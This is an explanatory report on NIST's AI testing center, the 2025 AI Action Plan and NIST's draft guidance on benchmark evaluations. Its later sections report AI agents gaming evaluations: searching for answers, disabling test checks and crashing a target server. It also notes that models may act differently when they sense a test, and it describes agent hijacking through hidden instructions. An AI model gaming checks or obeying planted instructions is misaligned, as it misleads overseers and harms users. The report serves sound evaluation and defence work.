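# NIST's role in building a US AI evaluation ecosystem after 2025

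## What NIST and its AI testing center are

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement and standards agency, part of the Department of Commerce. Since 2023 it has also housed a small unit that tests artificial intelligence (AI), including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST and the testing unit, in a policy document called America's AI Action Plan, to help build a national "ecosystem" for AI evaluations. NIST does not regulate AI, and both it and the unit rely on voluntary cooperation, including from companies that let the unit test their unreleased models.

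### Measurement without regulation

Most of NIST's work is unrelated to AI. Its laboratories work on communications, engineering, information technology, materials and physical measurement. It also calibrates instruments, accredits testing laboratories, runs time services and supplies reference materials, all of which are listed in the menus of its AI web page, *Super intelligence* (2017). A reference material is a sample, such as steel or blood serum, whose properties NIST has carefully measured. Another laboratory can measure the same sample with its own instrument to see how far off the instrument is.

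NIST's AI standards and guidance are also voluntary. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told the agency to write an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* describes NIST as the agency charged with developing voluntary AI standards, guidelines and best practices together with the people who will use them. A standard here is an agreed technical specification or procedure, which a company must follow only if a contract or law requires it.

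*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national safety standards. NIST can run something like a crash test on an AI model, but it cannot prescribe standards afterwards.

One reason to give AI testing to a measurement agency is that testing AI is itself a measurement problem. Two laboratories can give the same model different scores because they worded the questions differently or allowed it different tools, and NIST's usual work is standardizing conditions so that results can be compared. Chris Fall, the testing unit's director in May 2026, made roughly this case when he stressed the role of independent measurement science in understanding frontier AI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements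 With 3 Companies*).

The other part is political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at an awards ceremony in May 2025 that people want somewhere to go to ask, "Has someone checked out this model?" He added, "we’re not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A developer probably has less to fear from showing an unreleased model to an agency that can't fine it or block the release. A developer can also decline to share its model.

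### The Center and its three names

The Biden administration set up the testing unit (the Center) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden's executive order on AI. Its job then, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium of interested organizations. President Trump revoked the order within a week of returning to office in January 2025, but the institute continued to exist.

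On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a new list of tasks. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, meaning what he called censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. The Center did not move: slides from NIST (2025) confirm that it would continue to operate within the agency. The fullest short account of the tasks comes from a background paper for a congressional hearing of January 2026, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). Lutnick told the Center to:

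1. serve as industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and research;
2. conduct unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and of national security risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
3. lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems;
4. coordinate with other federal agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations;
5. establish voluntary agreements with private AI companies;
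6. work with NIST on guidelines and best practices for AI systems, and ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

Reporters disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network saw a sharp departure from the Biden years, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the Center's main role to be "more or less the same". FedScoop's view fits the daily work better, since the Center went on evaluating models, signing voluntary agreements and writing guidance. The change is easier to see in the Center's stated purpose. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes two tasks that the committee's summary leaves out or compresses. One is to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system or hidden triggers for its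 behavior. The other is to guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is trade diplomacy and has little to do with testing.

The episode also shows that the Center had a weak legal basis. A president's order created it, and a secretary's announcement was enough to rename and redirect it. In 2024, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee passed a bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, to authorize a similar center in law. At the time of the January 2026 hearing, the committee still described what the bill "would" do, which suggests it had not become law.

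The third name came out of a dispute about branding. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts regulations, contracts, grants and other documents that agencies had already issued. The next day NIST revised its web page on AI and posted a notice that it was updating its language "as directed".

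The Center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently within two weeks of the order. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a 12 October report on the planned transfer of three Center officials, already used the new name. On 28 October a trade reporter still described the Center as "recently renamed".

The new vocabulary changes almost nothing for testing. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter advised its clients that the order changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. "Super intelligence" in a federal document therefore covers the same technologies that Congress defined as AI in the 2020 Act, which are machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. AI researchers have long used the word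 differently, to mean a machine cleverer than any person. The firm did flag a possible new statutory definition, which Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose. Only Congress could adopt it.

### The Center and the rest of NIST

The Center and its parent, NIST, are easy to confuse because both produce work on evaluation. The most relevant part of NIST here is the Information Technology Laboratory, which is responsible for computing. NIST hosts the AI Risk Management Framework on that laboratory's web pages. When Lutnick reorganized the Center in June 2025, the Commerce Department named the laboratory as the Center's partner in helping industry develop voluntary standards, as the nonprofit SSTI reported at the time. By late November 2026, the corresponding lines on NIST's page about the Center described the same task but mentioned only "NIST staff". This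 may reflect a real change in who does the work or just looser wording.

Roughly, the Center deals with companies and tests particular models, while the laboratory and other NIST staff work on methods and standards meant for any AI system. The Center typically produces reports on named models. In April 2026, for instance, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Open-weight means that the developer has published the model's internal parameters so that anyone can run it. The Center can test such a model without an agreement with the developer.

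The wider agency does different work through its AI Consortium, which brought together more than 280 organizations after 2023. The consortium's task groups are drafting proposals for testing standards, designing templates for documenting AI systems and evaluations, and building a toolkit for assessing AI risks under a program called ARIA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes all of these projects. The consortium used to carry the AI Safety Institute's name and now carries NIST's, which makes it harder to distinguish the center from the wider agency.

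The Center also writes guidance, so the distinction is unclear in the other direction too. Soon after it was last renamed, it issued a document on how to prepare for and respond to incidents during AI training and evaluation, which NIST announced as the Center's work. The distinction still matters because a guide to good testing contains no findings about particular models, and a report on one model does not by itself give other evaluators a method they can use.

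### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation needs a model, a set of tasks, a way of giving the model those tasks and a rule for scoring its responses. The result is usually a number. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI released in October 2026. Scale developed it with the Center under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which allows a federal laboratory to work with an outside body. The details here come from FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

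The task set is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare AI systems. It consists of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. All of them concern dual-use chemistry, which can serve both good and harmful ends. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about synthesizing a protein, a process that might yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models.

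Before scoring a model, an evaluator has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing time to bring out the most the model can do. One evaluator might paste in each of the 600 questions once and accept the first answer, while another lets the same model search the chemical literature, make ten attempts at each question and choose the best. The two could easily get different scores, and the lower one would partly reflect how little the first evaluator tried. Underestimating a model in this way is a serious error in a test for dangerous abilities, because someone who wants to misuse the model may also try hard.

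The simplest scoring rule is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Scale reported that models were generally about 50% accurate on its own test and that the best reached roughly 67%. If every question counts equally, that is about 300 correct answers out of 600 for a typical model and about 400 for the best.

Besides accuracy, Scale tested whether models recognized a risky question and what they did next. The models' severity ratings differed significantly from the experts', and in most cases the models answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dual-use. Sehwag had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but she did not find that pattern.

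Her finding about refusals concerns safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a released model will help with. Safeguards can hide a capability from an evaluator, because a model that refuses chemistry questions may score low even if it could answer them correctly. Developers therefore often give the Center versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards reported. Some of that work is pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's release, when the developer can still fix a problem or hold the model back.

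Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Even a perfect accuracy score would not establish how much uplift a model gives a would-be chemist. A model that answers 400 of 600 questions correctly might provide little uplift if novices could find the same answers online, or a good deal if those are the questions on which novices get stuck. To measure uplift directly, an evaluator needs to compare people working with the model to people working with only, for example, a search engine and textbooks.

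A score can also be too high because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include test questions or answers. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that Scale therefore made sure the models had never seen the DualChem data. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a platform the agency unveiled in July 2026, offers similar protection if its data stay private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency planned to grade models in selected areas with exclusive data.

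DualChem is a question-and-answer test. Many newer evaluations test AI agents, which are systems that take many steps with tools, such as a browser or a command line, to reach a goal. For example, an agent might have to find and fix a bug in a piece of software, and a scorer, often another program, then checks whether the software works. An agent with access to the files may alter the check and pass without fixing the bug, a problem that question-and-answer tests mostly don't have. The Center discusses this problem in a research blog post titled *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

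## What the 2025 AI Action Plan asked NIST to do

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the Center. Trump had called for a plan in January, and the staff who wrote it drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Its three "pillars" are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each pillar consists of short policy sections, each ending with a bulleted list headed "Recommended Policy Actions".

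More than 25 of the plan's over 90 actions name NIST, according to the agency's slides for its advisory committee in March 2026 (NIST, 2026). The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations, so the total depends on how one divides the bullets. Many of NIST's tasks have little to do with testing models. For example, the White House wanted the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, and to help write security standards for data centers. Other tasks are only loosely related to evaluation, such as measuring how much AI raises productivity in healthcare or energy.

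Two sections of the plan deal directly with evaluation. "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem," in the innovation pillar, is mostly about helping others test. The section on national-security risks in frontier models, in the diplomacy and security pillar, requires the Center to do the testing itself.

### Five actions for an evaluations ecosystem

The ecosystem section opens by explaining that evaluations are how the AI industry assesses performance and reliability, and that they could help in regulated industries. The White House wrote that, over time, regulators should explore using them when applying existing law to AI. It seems to have been thinking of an agency or regulator that needs to know whether an AI system works well enough for a particular job. The opening does not discuss weapons or loss of human control.

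Five actions follow. None has a deadline or a sum of money attached, and only one contains a number.

The first is to publish guidelines and resources that federal agencies can use to run their own evaluations. The plan assigns this work to NIST, including the Center, and to no other agency. "Publish" is the firmest verb in the section, since anyone can check whether a document exists. The guidelines are meant to help agencies test AI systems for their "distinct missions and operations" and for compliance with existing law. A guide to comparing chatbots on a math benchmark would only partly meet that purpose, because a benefits office, for instance, needs to find out how often a system wrongly flags a claim.

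NIST matched this action to a draft guide on automated benchmark evaluations, two related publications and a cybersecurity profile for AI. The White House had asked for guidelines for federal agencies, but NIST's slide about the draft guide gives the goal as guidelines "for frontier developers". One document might serve both, although an agency that buys a finished product usually has different questions from the company that built it and much less access to the model.

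The second action is to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) lead it together with other federal science agencies. The science needs support. LawAI, a legal research group that welcomed the ecosystem section, described the science of evaluating AI capabilities as still in its infancy. But a grant, a workshop or a blog post would all count as "support", and with several lead agencies it is hard to hold any one responsible if little happens. The wording is broad enough that NIST cited this action on four slides, which cover general capability tests, simulated attacks on AI agents, a public request for information on agent security, and evaluations of systems that generate text, images and video.

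Under the third action, the Center should convene meetings at least twice a year for federal agencies and researchers to share what they have learned about building evaluations. There is no start date, but a full year with only one meeting would not meet this minimum. This is probably the cheapest of the five actions to carry out.

NIST matched the instruction to hold meetings on AI evaluations to a series of public webinars. More than 1,700 people registered for one in March 2026 on international AI standards, and more than 1,000 for one in April on building measurement probes into systems of AI agents. It is debatable whether these are the meetings the White House had in mind. The Information Technology Laboratory runs the series, not the Center, and a webinar on standards isn't an obvious place for people who build evaluations to share what they have learned. But any agency or researcher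 can attend, and the White House set no format. NIST's overview slide quotes the instruction but replaces the words naming the Center, federal agencies and the research community with an ellipsis.

The fourth action is for the Energy Department and NSF to invest in testbeds, which are secure, real-world settings where researchers can try out new AI systems and prepare them for the market. The fields include agriculture, transportation and healthcare delivery. "Invest" implies spending, but the text gives no amount. NIST has no assigned part in this action and reasonably left testbeds out of its mapping. Testbeds still matter to anyone who relies on NIST's methods, because they are a good place to check whether benchmark scores predict how a system will perform on a farm or hospital ward.

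The last action is for the Commerce Department to convene the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium should "empower" its members to create new measurement science together, which should make it possible to identify proven and scalable techniques and metrics that promote the development of AI. Of these steps, the department can complete only the convening by itself. Eight months after the plan came out, NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium under the heading "Looking Ahead".

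### Testing frontier models for national-security risks

NIST's other job, set out twelve pages later, concerns national security. The White House argued that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because America leads in AI, the risks in its frontier models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. The government should therefore study American models early, even if it trusts the companies that make them.

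The section has four recommended actions:

- The Center leads evaluations of frontier AI systems for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks.
- The Center leads assessments of adversaries' AI systems, looking for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors, and comparing their capabilities with those of American systems.
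- Federal agencies, including NIST and the Center, make it a priority to recruit leading AI researchers.
- The Center, national-security agencies and research institutions build, maintain and update evaluations for national-security risks.

The plan's biosecurity section repeats the last of these word for word. Elsewhere, the White House told the Center to examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

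The guidelines NIST writes to help others test AI have to be public and general enough for agencies whose systems it has never seen. By contrast, testing an unreleased model for help with bioweapons requires specialist knowledge, the developer's cooperation and some secrecy, because an attacker could learn from detailed results which model to use and what to ask it. The White House did not tell the Center to publish what it finds in American frontier models, and NIST describes its agreements with developers as providing for "confidential sharing" of results. Outsiders can therefore judge NIST's guidelines but may never learn whether the Center tested a particular model or what it found.

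The phrase "in partnership with" also limits the testing, since a developer can decline to take part. The White House did not name loss of human control among the risks to test for. The closest it came was in a section on research, which recommends a program on AI control led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, with help from the Center and NSF. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee explains "AI control" as ensuring that AI systems remain in human control. This research could eventually produce tests for frontier models, but the plan contains no instruction to run them. However, the White House introduced its list of risks with "such as", so the Center can add to it.

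Doing each job helps with the other to some extent. Someone who has spent weeks trying to get a dangerous answer out of a model learns things that belong in a guide to elicitation, and a published method lets outsiders judge how the Center tests. But both jobs need people with the same rare skills, which is presumably why recruitment is on the list. NIST ended its March presentation by asking its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

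### Legal weight

The plan makes recommendations, as the word "recommended" in the headings indicates. In their introduction, the White House officials describe its objective as "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". Congress did not pass the plan, which changes no statute and appropriates no money. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, labels it "enacted", but that label gives the plan no legal force.

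The plan is also not an executive order, which is a formal direction from the president to agencies. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. Trump issued three executive orders on AI the same day, but none was about evaluation. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, they dealt with the ideological neutrality of models that the government buys, exports of American AI technology, and permits for data centers.

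The plan still has political weight. NIST is part of the executive branch, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs, oversees the plan's implementation. If NIST's leaders ignored the plan, they would have to explain why. NIST also needed no new law for much of the work, since measurement and voluntary guidance were already part of its job. But the instructions could easily lapse. A later administration could drop them without repealing anything, and it is hard to see who could sue NIST over a failure such as a missed meeting.

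### What Congress heard in January 2026

Kratsios was the only witness when the House Research and Technology Subcommittee held a hearing on the plan on 14 January 2026. The members wanted information for a bill to reauthorize the National AI Initiative Act. In his written statement, which the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee published, he claimed that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution" over the previous six months. He gave examples from energy, exports and scientific research, but did not mention NIST or evaluations.

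The members raised both subjects themselves (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman, wanted to put the Center into law through his forthcoming bill, the Great American AI Act. He called the Center's model evaluations a "regulatory toolbox" that would save each regulator from inventing its own, and he thought it unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency for a long-term job. When he asked Kratsios whether Congress should put the Center into law, Kratsios called the Center important but gave no direct answer. He said the most important thing was for it to focus on what NIST is good at, which is standards.

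Sarah McBride, a Democrat, had proposed standard documents for reporting evaluations, a kind of nutrition label for AI models. Kratsios told her there was an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a small handful of frontier models. He said most companies would use smaller models that someone had adapted to a specific task with data the frontier developers never had. He therefore thought NIST would contribute most by developing the science of how to measure models, so that a bank or a hospital could evaluate the one it meant to use.

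Kratsios's argument supports the ecosystem section well. A hospital won't learn much from a frontier model's general score about an adapted version that reads its patients' scans. The argument is weaker as a case against testing frontier models. The plan he had signed includes a reason to test them, which is that new dangers are likely to appear there first. A framework for checking a hospital's model wouldn't reveal that a new general-purpose model can plan a cyberattack. His answer suggests that he would favor the ecosystem work if the Center had to choose between the two.

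Another Democrat, George Whitesides, asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Kratsios thought the government should fund researchers working on the problem. He added that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good.

Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the fiscal year 2026 budget cut NIST's funding by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory programs. Kratsios later told the full committee's chairman that AI was the one area where the administration had kept its proposed funding consistent. He did not say how much of that funding was for NIST.

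### How to tell whether the instructions were carried out

The White House set no measures of success for these actions, and the verbs it chose make some of them very easy to satisfy. When the Wilson Center audited the whole plan in August 2026, it could not verify 33 of the 103 recommendations from public evidence, and it found the record strongest where a department could comply by issuing a document. A useful measure of success therefore has to include some evidence that people used the document. For frontier models, it also has to allow for secrecy, so confirmation that a test took place may have to be enough.

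| Instruction | Who leads | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Publish guidelines and resources for agencies' own evaluations | NIST, including the Center | NIST has published final guidelines for federal agencies, and at least one agency has applied them to a system it uses |
| Support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models | NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies | The agencies have published new measurement methods, and evaluators elsewhere have adopted them |
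| Convene meetings at least twice a year | The Center | The Center has held two meetings a year on building evaluations, with both agencies and researchers taking part |
| Invest in testbeds | The Energy Department and NSF | Either agency has paid for a testbed, and researchers have tried out an AI system there |
| Convene the NIST AI Consortium | The Commerce Department | Members have met since July 2025 and have jointly produced a technique or metric |
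| Evaluate frontier models for national-security risks | The Center | The Center or a developer has confirmed such a test of a named model |
| Assess adversaries' AI systems | The Center | The Center has published findings on the security flaws of a foreign model as well as its capabilities |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Federal agencies, including NIST and the Center | Experienced AI researchers have joined, and the Center has more technical staff than in July 2025 |
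| Build, maintain and update national-security evaluations | The Center, security agencies and research institutions | The Center has described its set of tests and has replaced those that newer models have outgrown |

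## How NIST's draft guide says to run a benchmark evaluation

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the draft guide that NIST counted toward the White House's first action. The Center released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Language models are AI models that read and write text, and a benchmark evaluation is automated when software, rather than a person, scores each answer. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the main audience is technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. Federal agencies that use AI are deployers, though the practices partly reflect the Center's experience testing frontier models with American AI organizations.

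NIST appears not to have published a final version of its guide by early December 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on NIST's guide and still cites the January draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. *Best Practice* gives concrete instructions for choosing and running a test but does not cover interpreting the results.

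NIST's draft groups nine practices, numbered 1.1 to 3.3, into three stages. To see how they work, suppose a federal benefits agency wants to know whether a language model can answer the public's questions correctly. The agency and its numbers are hypothetical.

### Setting the objective and choosing a benchmark

Under Practice 1.1, an evaluator writes down what the results will be used for and what ability the test should measure. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes this as one of the central recommendations. For example, "Can the model answer benefits questions?" isn't specific enough because it leaves out whether the model will reply to the public directly or staff will check each reply. An agency can tolerate more errors from the model if staff check its replies.

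It also has to define a correct answer. One workable definition is a complete answer, under the rules in force, to a written question about eligibility for disability benefits. The International Network advises evaluators to state what their definition excludes and to measure different skills separately. Knowing a rule, applying it to someone's circumstances, and adding up that person's income are three different skills. If the agency combines them in a single score, it won't know which one caused the errors.

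Evaluators also choose between measuring average and worst-case performance. An average gives every error equal weight, but telling an eligible person not to apply may cost that person months of income, while a vague reply may require only a phone call. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's statement that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". NIST classed worst-case measurement as an emerging practice.

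Practice 1.2 is selecting benchmarks. The evaluator documents what each candidate measures and whether it measures the relevant ability directly or by proxy. A careless evaluator at the agency would pick a famous set of law-exam questions because the model's developer had already published a score on it. Models that do well on law exams may also do well on benefits questions, but the evaluator hasn't checked. The exam may also be multiple-choice, whereas claimants write in their own words.

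The International Network suggests inspecting test questions by hand, checking that they are appropriately difficult, and finding a baseline such as human performance. A score of 85% looks good if the agency's experienced staff score 80% on the same questions, but bad if they score 98%. Contamination is also a risk, because if the agency takes its questions from its own website's help pages, the model might recite the official answers but still fail when a claimant describes the same problem differently.

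It's quite possible that no existing benchmark fits. The agency would then have to write its own questions, perhaps from old letters and calls, and get experienced caseworkers to agree on the answers. That is a large job, and the International Network left it out of its guide.

### Running the test

The evaluator next designs a protocol, the full set of test procedures from prompt wording to scoring. The Princeton researchers list four principles from Practice 2.1: comparability between models, external validity (whether a result holds in real use), cost control, and performance optimization, NIST's term for elicitation.

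These principles can conflict. Giving two models identical prompts can still be unfair, because the wording may happen to suit one of them better. The International Network recommends scoring all outputs the same way and letting the purpose of the test decide how strictly to standardize the prompts. If the agency will write a new prompt for whichever model it buys, it should put equal effort into tuning a prompt for each candidate.

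Whether to allow internet access is a harder choice, and Smith reports that the Center considers it particularly consequential. If the test questions come from the agency's website, a model with a search tool could look up the answers. But if the real service will search that website, a test without search would measure a different product. The agency could allow search and use questions whose answers aren't written out anywhere online, so the model has to find the rule and apply it.

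The easiest way to spoil the test is to tune the prompt on the questions that produce the final score. Suppose the agency has 400 questions and the model gets 82% of them right. An evaluator reads the wrong answers, notices that the model gets the asset limit for couples wrong, adds the limit to the prompt and runs the same 400 questions again. After several rounds of this, the score is 93%. Some of that gain may carry over to new questions, but some exists only because the prompt now contains answers to these ones.

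The International Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The agency could use 4 questions for first experiments, 300 for tuning and 96 for the final score, and its evaluators should not look at the 96 until they have finished tuning. An evaluator with a very large question set could tune on a smaller share.

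The evaluator also decides how many times to ask each question and how to combine the answers. These choices can greatly change the result. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly each time, independently of its other attempts, and the evaluator asks five times. The average score will be about 70%. If one correct answer in five is enough, a rule known as pass@5, the model succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. If all five must be correct, the probability is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Someone testing for a dangerous ability has good reason to use pass@5, because an attacker can keep trying. But a claimant will usually ask once and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so an agency that relied on pass@5 would badly overestimate how often claimants get correct answers.

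Claimants need answers in ordinary prose, and automated scoring of prose usually relies on a second language model as the judge. The judge might accept a reply that gives the correct income limit but omits the application deadline. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to compare the judge's scores with human scores on a representative sample.

The rest of this stage covers the test's code, records and bugs. The International Network recommends starting with small runs, saving complete transcripts and recording the exact model version, settings and provider, since the same model can have different capabilities on different providers. Evaluators should also read the answers marked wrong. In the agency's test, some might be refusals to give legal advice, and others might be correct replies that the judge rejected because the answer key predated the latest rule change.

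Some evidence suggests that reading the raw output is worthwhile. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, assessed the draft by evaluating language models that recommended houses to potential buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that its staff used automated scoring but needed manual audits to catch invented content and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed.

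### Analyzing and reporting the results

Suppose the model answers 88 of the 96 held-back questions correctly, or about 92%. Under Practice 3.1, the evaluator reports this score with a standard error or confidence interval, because a different 96 questions, or another run of the same ones, would probably have produced a different score. NIST also cautioned, in a passage the Princeton researchers quote with approval, that these statistics may not account for factors such as prompt format. The agency can check for this by rewording its prompt and testing again. If the score falls to 80%, a narrow interval around 92% would have understated the uncertainty.

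In Practice 3.2, which covers sharing, NIST suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The agency evaluating the model may learn more from the individual results than from the total. If six of the eight errors concern self-employed people, it can send questions about them to staff and use the model for the rest. It would have to remove any personal details before releasing transcripts.

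Practice 3.3 is to make only qualified claims. For example, a defensible report on a model that answers benefits questions would name the version of the model, describe the prompt and reference material, and state that it correctly answered 88 of 96 written questions about disability eligibility under the rules of a given month. It would also give the uncertainty and, if all the questions were in English, say so. A manager could then see that the result doesn't cover housing benefits or Spanish speakers, which a careless claim that the model "answers benefits questions with 92% accuracy" would leave out.

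### When a benchmark is the wrong instrument

NIST wrote in the draft that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". According to Smith's summary, they work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well for evaluations that are subjective, dynamic or have people in the loop. Eligibility questions are fairly structured, and caseworkers can verify the answers, but these questions are less stable because a new rule can make the answer key wrong. Whether a letter sounds kind is subjective. Whether claimants fill in their forms correctly after talking to the model depends partly on the claimants, so the agency would need a study with real people to measure it.

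For now, the agency would also have to decide for itself whether a score of 92% is good enough and what to do next. NFHA asked NIST to recommend courses of action for evaluators who discover that a system causes harm or is unfit for its purpose.

The Center said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. In August NIST (2026) opened a comment period on another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a framework called TEVV-Athlon. NIST followed in November with a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

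### Why AI agents are harder to test

Suppose the agency now buys an AI agent that can open claim files, change addresses and issue payments. The obvious automated check, comparing the final state of the records with the correct one, can miss mistakes the agent made along the way. The agent might pay the wrong person, reverse the payment and then pay the right one. Or it might read a stranger's medical file before opening the claimant's. The final balances would be correct in both cases, so the agent would pass.

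To find such steps, someone has to examine the transcript, the record of everything the agent did. The Princeton researchers did this for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They had a language model check each transcript against rules such as verifying the customer's identity and charging the correct amount. It quoted evidence of each violation and rated its severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common failure across all the models tested, which the researchers say final accuracy scores would not have revealed. Their wider study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They call the findings preliminary, and the language model checking the transcripts can also make mistakes.

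NIST's draft covers agents as well as chatbots. One commenter, a group that wants independent credentials for AI agents, called this coverage "thorough and timely". The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) lists the settings involved, including the agent's scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it running), limits on computing, time and money, and conditions for stopping an open-ended task. The International Network left agents out of its guide and referred readers to NIST's draft, among other works.

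Agents can also cheat. In a blog post, the Center sorted the cases of cheating in its own evaluation logs into two categories, solution contamination and grader gaming. NIST says solution contamination occurs when a model gets access during the test to information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming occurs when a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring and scores highly without doing the intended task.

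The Center found both on well-known benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string, some agents searched the internet for the strings and for walkthroughs. At least 0.3% of the logs contained a success due to this cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, agents looked up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of logs, and in at least 0.2% they passed by disabling the checks that would have caught their errors. On the Center's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents were supposed to break into a server through a known security flaw, but NIST reports that some crashed the server with a denial-of-service attack.

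The percentages are small, but they are lower bounds, and even a little cheating can distort results on hard tasks. If agents solve a task legitimately in 3 of 1,000 runs, three more successes through cheating would double the apparent success rate. This matters a lot in frontier-risk testing, where evaluators may be looking for the first few successes on a difficult attack.

Cutting off internet access helps but doesn't remove every leak. A software project's stored history may contain the fix the agent is supposed to write. NIST recounts that the Center discovered agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally included in a configuration file. At the benefits agency, an agent might find the file of expected outcomes, or mark a claim "resolved" without resolving it.

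The Center's remedy is to review transcripts, using AI tools to pick out suspicious ones for people to read. NIST says these tools worked more reliably when staff gave them each task's intended solution, presumably because that made shortcuts easier to spot. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network warns that a model may be aware of the test without mentioning it, and says that how to measure this unspoken awareness is an open research question.

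### NIST's other work on agents

The Center has also tested whether outsiders can take control of an agent. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For instance, a claimant could upload a medical letter with a line of invisible text telling the agent to approve the claim. AgentDojo is a public framework for testing resistance to such attacks. According to NIST, the Center's technical staff spent several days fixing bugs in it and adding new attacks. These use hidden instructions to try to make the agent run an attacker's code, steal a database or send phishing messages automatically.

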